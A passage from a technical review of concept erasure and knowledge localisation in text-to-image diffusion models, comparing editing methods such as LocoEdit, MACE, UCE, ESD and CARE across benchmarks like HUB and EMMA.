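Other experiments by Hase and colleagues partly answer this. They tried four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, on five different tasks. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They found similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and with a search that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

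Of the five tasks, the closest to concept erasure was erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the correct answer. Tracing was no more useful for that task. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the correct answer from a noisy name, which is an odd goal for an editor but almost the same setup as causal tracing.

Their explanation is that each layer of a transformer adds to a running sum, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They note that this would be surprising, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

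Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing. It drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Tracing may therefore help an editor choose the token even when it's a poor guide to the layer. The researchers limit their conclusion to short English prompts about facts, two language models, and edits to MLPs.

Later work examined the reverse question of whether a successful edit is evidence for a location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* adapts language-model alignment methods to find the best possible edit at a given site. It presents a case where the edits seem to provide strong evidence for a location, but the localisation clearly fails because edits to randomly chosen attention heads worked about as well as edits to the heads picked by the localisation search.

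For erasure, a fair test of where to edit also has to measure what the edit damages. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that, for language models, the value of restricting unlearning to certain parameters is uncertain because earlier evaluations didn't thoroughly examine the trade-off between forgetting the target and keeping other knowledge.

### Would the result hold in an image generator?

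The CLIP text encoder probably behaves much like GPT-J. It has the same kind of running sum, and ReFACT, which computes its weight change with ROME's formula, also works when applied to almost any block.

Location should matter more in the U-Net because every cross-attention layer receives the vector for "Gogh" directly from the text encoder. If an edit stops the third layer from responding to the name, the eighth layer can still respond to it and add the style. An edit to a few cross-attention layers therefore has to include the ones that respond most strongly to the name, and LocoGen uses a prompt swap to find those layers.

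Hase and colleagues' design would be easy to apply here. For 100 artists and the 15 two-layer windows of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a researcher could measure how much style disappears during the temporary swap and after a LocoEdit edit of the same window. With ten prompts for each artist and window, this takes 30,000 pictures, as many as Lu and colleagues generated to check the general quality of one edited model. The analysis would test whether an artist's swap results predict the best window to edit for that artist, beyond what the average over all artists predicts.

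Some newer methods choose where to edit by estimating more directly what an edit would do. Li, Liu and colleagues describe RAZOR, which ranks modules of the text encoder using gradients from both the concepts to forget and the concepts to keep. A module that responds strongly to "Van Gogh" could still rank low because changing it would also harm the model's ability to imitate Monet, which causal tracing cannot take into account.

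### Why tracing and LocoGen disagree

Tracing found that most cross-attention layers were unimportant, while LocoGen can remove a style by changing the prompt in two or three of them. A small made-up network shows how both results can be correct.

Suppose Van Gogh's style reaches the picture along two paths. The first is a pair of cross-attention layers that LocoGen located, each of which adds 0.3 to the style's strength. The second is the other 14 cross-attention layers, which together add 0.4. A later residual block receives the total, and the style is visible if the total is above 0.65. A layer adds nothing if it receives the artist's name with noise added or a neutral prompt such as "a painting".

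| Intervention | Strength of style | Style visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1.0 | yes |
| Noisy name in all layers | 0 | no |
| Noisy name, one located layer restored | 0.3 | no |
| Noisy name, both located layers restored | 0.6 | no |
| Noisy name, later residual block restored | 1.0 | yes |
| Neutral prompt in one located layer | 0.7 | yes |
| Neutral prompt in both located layers | 0.4 | no |
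| Neutral prompt in two of the other 14 layers | about 0.94 | yes |

Causal tracing tests whether restoring one layer is sufficient. No single cross-attention layer is, so tracing finds only the residual block. LocoGen tests whether layers are necessary. It finds a pair of cross-attention layers because the other 14 can't reach 0.65 without them. The pair can't reach 0.65 alone either, so restoring both layers together would also fail.

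If each path added 0.7 instead, either one would be sufficient and neither would be necessary.

A real U-Net is more complicated, because each layer changes the image features that later layers use. But if the explanation is right, restoring all 16 cross-attention layers at once in a corrupted run should bring the style back, even though restoring them one at a time usually doesn't. Restoring only LocoGen's two layers would show whether those two are enough.

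### Three meanings of "stored"

Basu and colleagues used tracing to conclude that residual blocks and self-attention layers store much of the U-Net's knowledge. With LocoGen, they describe that knowledge as stored in a few cross-attention layers. The two conclusions sound contradictory because "stored" can mean that a site carries a concept, controls it, or is the only place that holds it.

A site carries a concept if its activation contains enough information to produce that concept. Restoring the residual block's activation in the example shows that the block carries the style. That doesn't make it a good place to edit, because the same activation also contains the house, the sky and everything else in the picture. The block may also have no parameters specific to Van Gogh, because other layers supplied the style.

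A site controls a concept if changing the site determines whether the concept appears. LocoGen's prompt swap and a successful edit both test this directly. Several sites can control the same concept. In the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, editing either the first layer of the text encoder or a few cross-attention layers in the U-Net can suppress Van Gogh's style. Control is enough for an edit to work on ordinary prompts, so the choice between two sites that both control a concept depends on how much damage each edit does and how easily someone can undo it.

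The claim that a site is the only place that holds a concept is much stronger. If it were true, no prompt or other input could bring the concept back after the edit, as long as the rest of the model stayed the same. Neither site meets this standard. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that DiffQuickFix leaves the concept in the U-Net, where an optimised prompt might still reach it. After LocoGen's edits, the evaluators saw only a partial loss of style in most pictures, so other layers must supply some of the style.

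Kumar and colleagues avoid searching for a site to edit by choosing a layer that every prompt has to pass through. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, they replace the layer between the text encoder and the generator with a transcoder, a small network that imitates the layer but splits its signal into separate features. They then switch off the features that respond to the target concept. On FLUX, their method was up to 21 percentage points better at removing styles than the methods they compared it with. They changed the kind of edit as well as the site, so the result doesn't show how much the location helped.

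They describe the change as permanent even for someone with the model's files, because swapping the text encoder doesn't undo it. That protection is weak if the developer has already released the unedited generator, since anyone can copy the old layer back. The new layer also controls only what the rest of the generator receives from the prompt. The other weights stay the same, so the generator can still draw Van Gogh's style if it receives the right signal.

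## What tests of the edited models find

Most of the scores so far come from a method's developers or from a team testing a rival method. Two benchmarks come from groups that didn't include a method of their own. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB; Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods, and *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) compared five. The details below are from the later version of HUB.

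| | HUB | EMMA |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 33: ten celebrities, ten artists, ten cartoon and game characters, three kinds of unsafe content | 206: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos, seven kinds of unsafe content |
| Prompts | about 10,000 per concept in the main test, written by a language model | the name, the name with a prefix, synonyms, short and long descriptions |
| Judges | a face detector, a classifier for unsafe content, a vision-language model for artists and characters | different classifiers for each group |
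| Base model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 2.1 for Forget-Me-Not |
| Methods that use attention maps | MACE | MACE, Forget-Me-Not |

Both benchmarks also test ESD and UCE, which don't use attention maps. Neither benchmark tests DiffQuickFix, LocoEdit, ConceptPrune or CAD-Erase, and neither do the two other comparisons discussed below. None of the four therefore tests an edit whose location was chosen by causal tracing or a prompt swap. Earlier sections gave outside scores for DiffQuickFix on UnlearnCanvas and for LocoEdit on newer generators, but those scores came from teams with a competing method.

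### Prompts that name the target

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the target still appeared. For EMMA, the figure is 100 minus the published erasure score, and the prompt is a short phrase containing the concept's name.

| Targets | Unedited 1.4 or 1.5 | ESD | UCE | MACE | Unedited 2.1 | Forget-Me-Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUB: celebrities | 62.8 | 8.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | – |
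| HUB: artists | 63.8 | 9.8 | 36.3 | 19.6 | – | – |
| HUB: characters | 68.3 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 | – | – |
| HUB: unsafe content | 64.7 | 34.3 | 60.3 | 34.4 | – | – |
| EMMA: objects | 94.3 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 1.4 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| EMMA: celebrities | 89.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 90.5 | 78.0 |
| EMMA: art styles | 67.8 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 52.5 | 23.8 |
| EMMA: logos | 42.7 | 9.9 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 42.8 | 24.2 |
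| EMMA: unsafe content | 52.9 | 19.5 | 37.6 | 18.6 | 33.8 | 33.3 |

MACE erases named concepts well in both benchmarks, as its developers reported, but it clearly beats ESD and UCE only on objects. In HUB, artists' styles appear half as often after ESD as after MACE. Van Gogh's style appeared in 67.9% of the unedited model's pictures, compared with 2.9% after ESD, 14.6% after MACE and 24.2% after UCE.

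UCE and MACE both did much worse on artists in HUB than on styles in EMMA. The prompts may explain the difference. EMMA's contain only "a photo in the style of" and the artist's name, while HUB's describe whole scenes, such as a Paris street or a field of wildflowers, and also mention the artist. Longer prompts have more words that can pick up the style from the name. This would hurt UCE more than MACE, which corrects the surrounding words, and UCE's results did drop more. But the benchmarks also differ in their settings and judges, so this explanation is only a guess.

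Forget-Me-Not had no effect on the objects it was meant to erase, yet the model's success with randomly chosen other objects fell from 92.9% to 75.0%. Target art styles appeared 55% less often after the edit, but other styles appeared 68% less often. Target celebrities and other celebrities both appeared about 15% less often. This is closer to general damage than to erasure, as one would expect from a loss with no term for preserving image quality.

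The settings may explain some of the failure, since Forget-Me-Not needs tuning by hand for each concept, which is hardly practical for 206 concepts. It also cannot be compared directly with MACE because the two use different base models, but the comparison with unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1 is fair.

Unsafe content was the hardest category for ESD, UCE and MACE in both benchmarks. Moon and colleagues trained one model to remove nudity, violence and disturbing images together, which is a broader task than the nudity tests in earlier sections. On the I2P prompts, their detector flagged 33.9% of pictures from the unedited model, 27.4% after MACE and 35.6% after UCE. UCE had greatly reduced nudity on the same prompts in other tests, but this detector also counts much of the other unsafe content in I2P.

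### Prompts that only describe the target

HUB's prompts for people, artists and characters all name the target, so they are elaborate but direct. EMMA also includes descriptions written by ChatGPT that avoid the name. One for a dog mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail. Wei and colleagues checked with human raters that people understood what the descriptions referred to. This table shows how often the target object still appeared:

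| Prompt | Unedited 1.4 | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| Synonyms | 59.1 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 9.5 |
| Short description | 70.7 | 32.4 | 22.0 | 23.6 |
| Long description | 76.8 | 38.3 | 26.2 | 29.5 |

With MACE, an erased object almost never appears when the prompt names it, but it appears in nearly three pictures out of ten when the prompt describes it instead. MACE still removes about 62% of the objects that the unedited model draws from long descriptions, and UCE removes about 66%. MACE's advantage on synonyms agrees with its developers' tests, but the advantage disappears with descriptions, perhaps because MACE learns from prompts that contain the object's name. In "an airplane above the clouds", its correction for "clouds" is fitted to a vector that already contains some information from "airplane". If a prompt doesn't contain the word "airplane",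 the vectors for its words are different.

Long descriptions are a weak test of erasure for celebrities and styles, because the unedited model draws the right celebrity from them in only 7.5% of pictures and the right style in 10.9%. After editing with MACE, the right style appears in 6.9%. MACE's published score of 93.1 on the style test is therefore mostly due to the original model, which scores 89.1 without any edit.

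### Image quality and cost

In HUB, the average FID on COCO captions was 13.20 for the unedited model, 13.31 for MACE, 13.78 for UCE and 14.17 for ESD. MACE's pictures are therefore statistically about as close to real photographs as the unedited model's. Moon and colleagues also computed the FID between the edited and unedited models' pictures. It was 4.56 for MACE and 3.38 for UCE, so by this measure MACE changes ordinary pictures more than UCE does.

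MACE came sixth of the seven methods in HUB's average ranking, and UCE came first. Much of MACE's low rank comes from one category, unsafe content. Removing this content raised MACE's FID to 22.15 and lowered its score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, from 0.17 to −1.40. Without that category, MACE has the best FID of the seven instead of the fifth best. For this test, Moon and colleagues added another method's word list to MACE's own, which may have made the edit too strong.

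Researchers also tested whether pictures still show the other details in a prompt after a concept is erased. If the prompt puts Ariana Grande in front of a skyline with a hot air balloon, a vision-language model checks the picture for the skyline and the balloon. Excluding unsafe content, it found 56.4% of such details in the unedited model's pictures and 56.6% after MACE, so the erasure did no measurable harm to the rest of the scene.

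EMMA's FID is harder to interpret because it compares pictures made from the test prompts with COCO photographs. For art styles, the FID improved from 111 to 92 after MACE and to 86 after ESD. If an edited model produces something like a photograph when prompted for a Van Gogh, its pictures will be closer to COCO's, so the improvement may reflect only the loss of the style.

Wei and colleagues also found that edited models took two to ten times as long as unedited ones to generate a picture, but the software used for each test probably explains the differences in time. MACE and UCE only replace numbers in existing matrices, which adds no computation. MACE's time also ranges from 4.3 to 19.2 seconds between categories, although the network stays the same size.

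### How much related concepts suffer

The two benchmarks use different methods to select the target's neighbours. Moon and colleagues take the 100 words from WordNet, a dictionary database, that are closest to the target according to CLIP. Wei and colleagues ask ChatGPT for the five most similar concepts in the same category and compare them with randomly chosen ones. The figures are the percentage of pictures that show the concept in the prompt, so higher is better.

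| Concepts to keep | Unedited | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUB: words near a celebrity | 48.2 | 20.4 | 37.1 | 24.1 |
| HUB: words near an artist | 69.8 | 38.4 | 69.6 | 46.9 |
| HUB: words near a character | 57.8 | 32.9 | 50.3 | 38.3 |
| EMMA: random objects | 94.4 | 87.8 | 93.4 | 91.6 |
| EMMA: similar objects | 94.5 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| EMMA: similar celebrities | 82.2 | 68.6 | 81.4 | 89.5 |
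| EMMA: similar art styles | 68.7 | 20.0 | 30.2 | 58.1 |

MACE lowers the model's score by three points on random objects and by fifteen on objects similar to the erased one, so a test that uses only random concepts misses most of the damage. Erasing "bicycle", for instance, makes it harder for the model to draw a motorbike.

For art, the benchmarks seem to contradict each other. In HUB, UCE barely affects styles similar to the erased artist's, while in EMMA it loses more than half of the similar styles and MACE loses far fewer. This is probably because UCE erased less strongly in HUB, where the target's style remained in 36% of pictures, than in EMMA, where it remained in under 5%. The same method can do more or less damage to similar styles depending on how strongly it erases, so a score for that damage means little without the erasure score.

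MACE's results for celebrities also differ between EMMA and HUB. In EMMA, the face detector recognised similar celebrities more often after MACE than before. An edit is unlikely to make the model better at generating other people's faces, so the edited model may be producing more frontal portraits, which are easier for the detector. In HUB, MACE halved the success rate for words related to a celebrity, including ordinary words such as "prince" and "rapper" that do not appear on a list of celebrities to protect.

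Individual cases in HUB show how erasing one concept can damage others, although each rests on ten pictures. After MACE erased Van Gogh, the judge still recognised Manet in nine of ten pictures, down from ten, and Renoir in seven, down from nine. The erasure also affected pictures of famous people who were not painters, as "Darwin" fell from nine to three and "Woolf" from nine to none. Erasing Mickey Mouse with ESD, UCE or MACE also removed Minnie Mouse completely. After MACE erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the edited model drew bananas in the wrong colour.

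### Shared directions in the value vectors

The banana result fits an explanation by Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026). In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, they argue that the value vectors of related concepts share directions. Artists share patterns of colour and brushwork, for example, and celebrities share the general structure of a face. An edit that removes the target's whole direction therefore also removes part of the related concepts.

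Their starting point is AdaVD, a method that edits the value vectors during generation and leaves the weights alone. If $t$ is the target's value vector and $v$ is one from the user's prompt, AdaVD computes

$$v'=v-\delta\,\frac{t^\top v}{t^\top t}\,t$$

The gate $\delta$ opens when $v$ points in a similar direction to $t$. Suppose the first coordinate represents painterly texture in general and the second represents what is peculiar to Van Gogh, so that Van Gogh is (1, 1) and Monet is (1, 0), with $\delta=1$ for both. The edit changes Van Gogh to (0, 0), as intended, but it also changes Monet to (0.5, −0.5), which halves Monet's painterly texture and adds a second component opposite in sign to Van Gogh's.

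The proposed correction is called CARE. It records the value vectors of $M$ concepts to keep, six by default, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $B$. It then replaces the direction $t$ in the subtraction with

$$d=\left(\frac1M B^\top B+\gamma I\right)^{-1}t$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that are prominent in the kept concepts. With Monet as the only kept concept and $\gamma=0.2$, the matrix in brackets has 1.2 and 0.2 on its diagonal, so $d$ is about (0.83, 5). Monet now becomes (0.97, −0.16), much closer to its original vector. Van Gogh becomes (0.81, −0.14), which keeps most of the painterly texture but loses what was specific to him. A very large $\gamma$ reproduces AdaVD's edit, while a very small one leaves every combination of the kept vectors unchanged.

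Upman and colleagues tested CARE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and copied the other methods' scores from AdaVD's evaluation. A lower CLIP-Score means stronger erasure. The FID here apparently compares pictures of a neighbouring concept before and after the edit, so a lower value means less change.

| Erased concept | Measure | MACE | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | CLIP-Score (28.51 unedited) | 20.78 | 20.28 | 19.42 |
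| | FID for Mickey Mouse | 118.01 | 5.72 | 4.43 |
| Van Gogh | CLIP-Score (29.21 unedited) | 27.74 | 24.87 | 23.63 |
| | FID for Monet | 69.79 | 2.66 | 2.44 |
| Bruce Lee | CLIP-Score (30.77 unedited) | 25.04 | 20.67 | 18.42 |
| | FID for Tom Cruise | 71.20 | 13.11 | 5.89 |

AdaVD accounts for most of the improvement over MACE, and its gate probably helps by leaving dissimilar prompts unchanged. CARE's further gain is large for Tom Cruise and small for Monet. However, CARE erases targets less thoroughly than AdaVD when several are erased together. After the joint erasure of Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, Mickey's CLIP-Score was 22.55 with CARE and 19.93 with AdaVD.

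CARE may not preserve other characters well. When it erased only Snoopy, the CLIP-Score fell from 27.30 to 22.74 for SpongeBob and from 26.50 to 23.92 for Mickey, while AdaVD left both almost unchanged. Upman and colleagues treat these scores as secondary, but SpongeBob's drop is about half as large as Snoopy's, which is hard to reconcile with an FID that indicates almost no change.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since Upman and colleagues do not measure how much the value vectors overlap. Their best support comes from erasing Bruce Lee with AdaVD at different values of $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ rises, the edit removes more of the shared part and the FID for Tom Cruise climbs steadily from 4.09 to 11.72. A second experiment, in which they chose kept concepts closely related to Bruce Lee, fits less well. The erasure became weaker, as the explanation predicts, but the FID for Tom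 Cruise rose from 6.53 to 9.98, although protecting more of the shared structure should have lowered it.

The explanation probably applies to permanent edits too, because closed-form edits also disturb concepts that overlap with the target. CARE addresses the same problem one step later, after the model applies the value matrix, but like Concept Replacer, it works only while the software runs it.

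### Steering away from a concept or removing it

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a model can stop drawing a concept such as Van Gogh's style. In avoidance, a prompt with his name steers the sampler away from the style, but the model can still have the knowledge needed to draw it. In removal, the model loses the ability to draw the style, so images of it become unlikely whatever guides the sampler. The sampler then produces something similar that the model can still draw.

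Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three artists. With ordinary prompts for the erased objects, avoidance and removal look alike. A classifier recognised the target in 4.4% of pictures after UCE, 3.6% after ESD-x and 0.6% after gradient ascent, which trains the model to make pictures of the target less likely. The differences appeared in several other tests for leftover knowledge. UCE and both versions of ESD left traces of the concept in most of these tests, and gradient ascent left far fewer.

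Researchers have often been able to recover supposedly erased concepts from edited models.

The pictures the model draws in place of the target give a further clue. As gradient ascent grew stronger, they tended to settle on the same substitute. ESD produced more varied pictures, closer to what the model draws without a prompt. This clue is less useful for methods such as MACE, where the user chooses the replacement. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also note that avoidance can give a consistent substitute too.

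Removal damages other concepts more. The classifier recognised other concepts in about 78% of pictures from the unedited model, 75.0% after UCE and 71.3% after ESD-x, but only 52.2% after gradient ascent. Whether such a loss is a fault depends on the purpose of the edit. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also affect Edvard Munch, and they have no general answer.

UCE and ESD-x, the two methods that clearly fall under avoidance and edit only cross-attention, change how the U-Net responds to text without changing the layers that turn image features into brushstrokes. But ESD-u also falls under avoidance, and it trains the U-Net outside cross-attention, so the location of the edit can't fully explain why a method falls under avoidance. The training target also differs, since ESD is trained to change how the prompt guides the model, while gradient ascent directly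 lowers the likelihood of the pictures. The study doesn't test gradient ascent restricted to the cross-attention layers, which would show whether the location or the target matters more.

There is less evidence about edits guided by attention maps. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues mention MACE once, among methods whose results depend on the kind of test, but give no scores for it, and they did not test Forget-Me-Not. Both methods change only the cross-attention layers and train on attention to the concept's name, which suggests that they work by avoidance. But Forget-Me-Not also damages other concepts, which shows that editing these layers can destroy a good deal of unrelated ability too.
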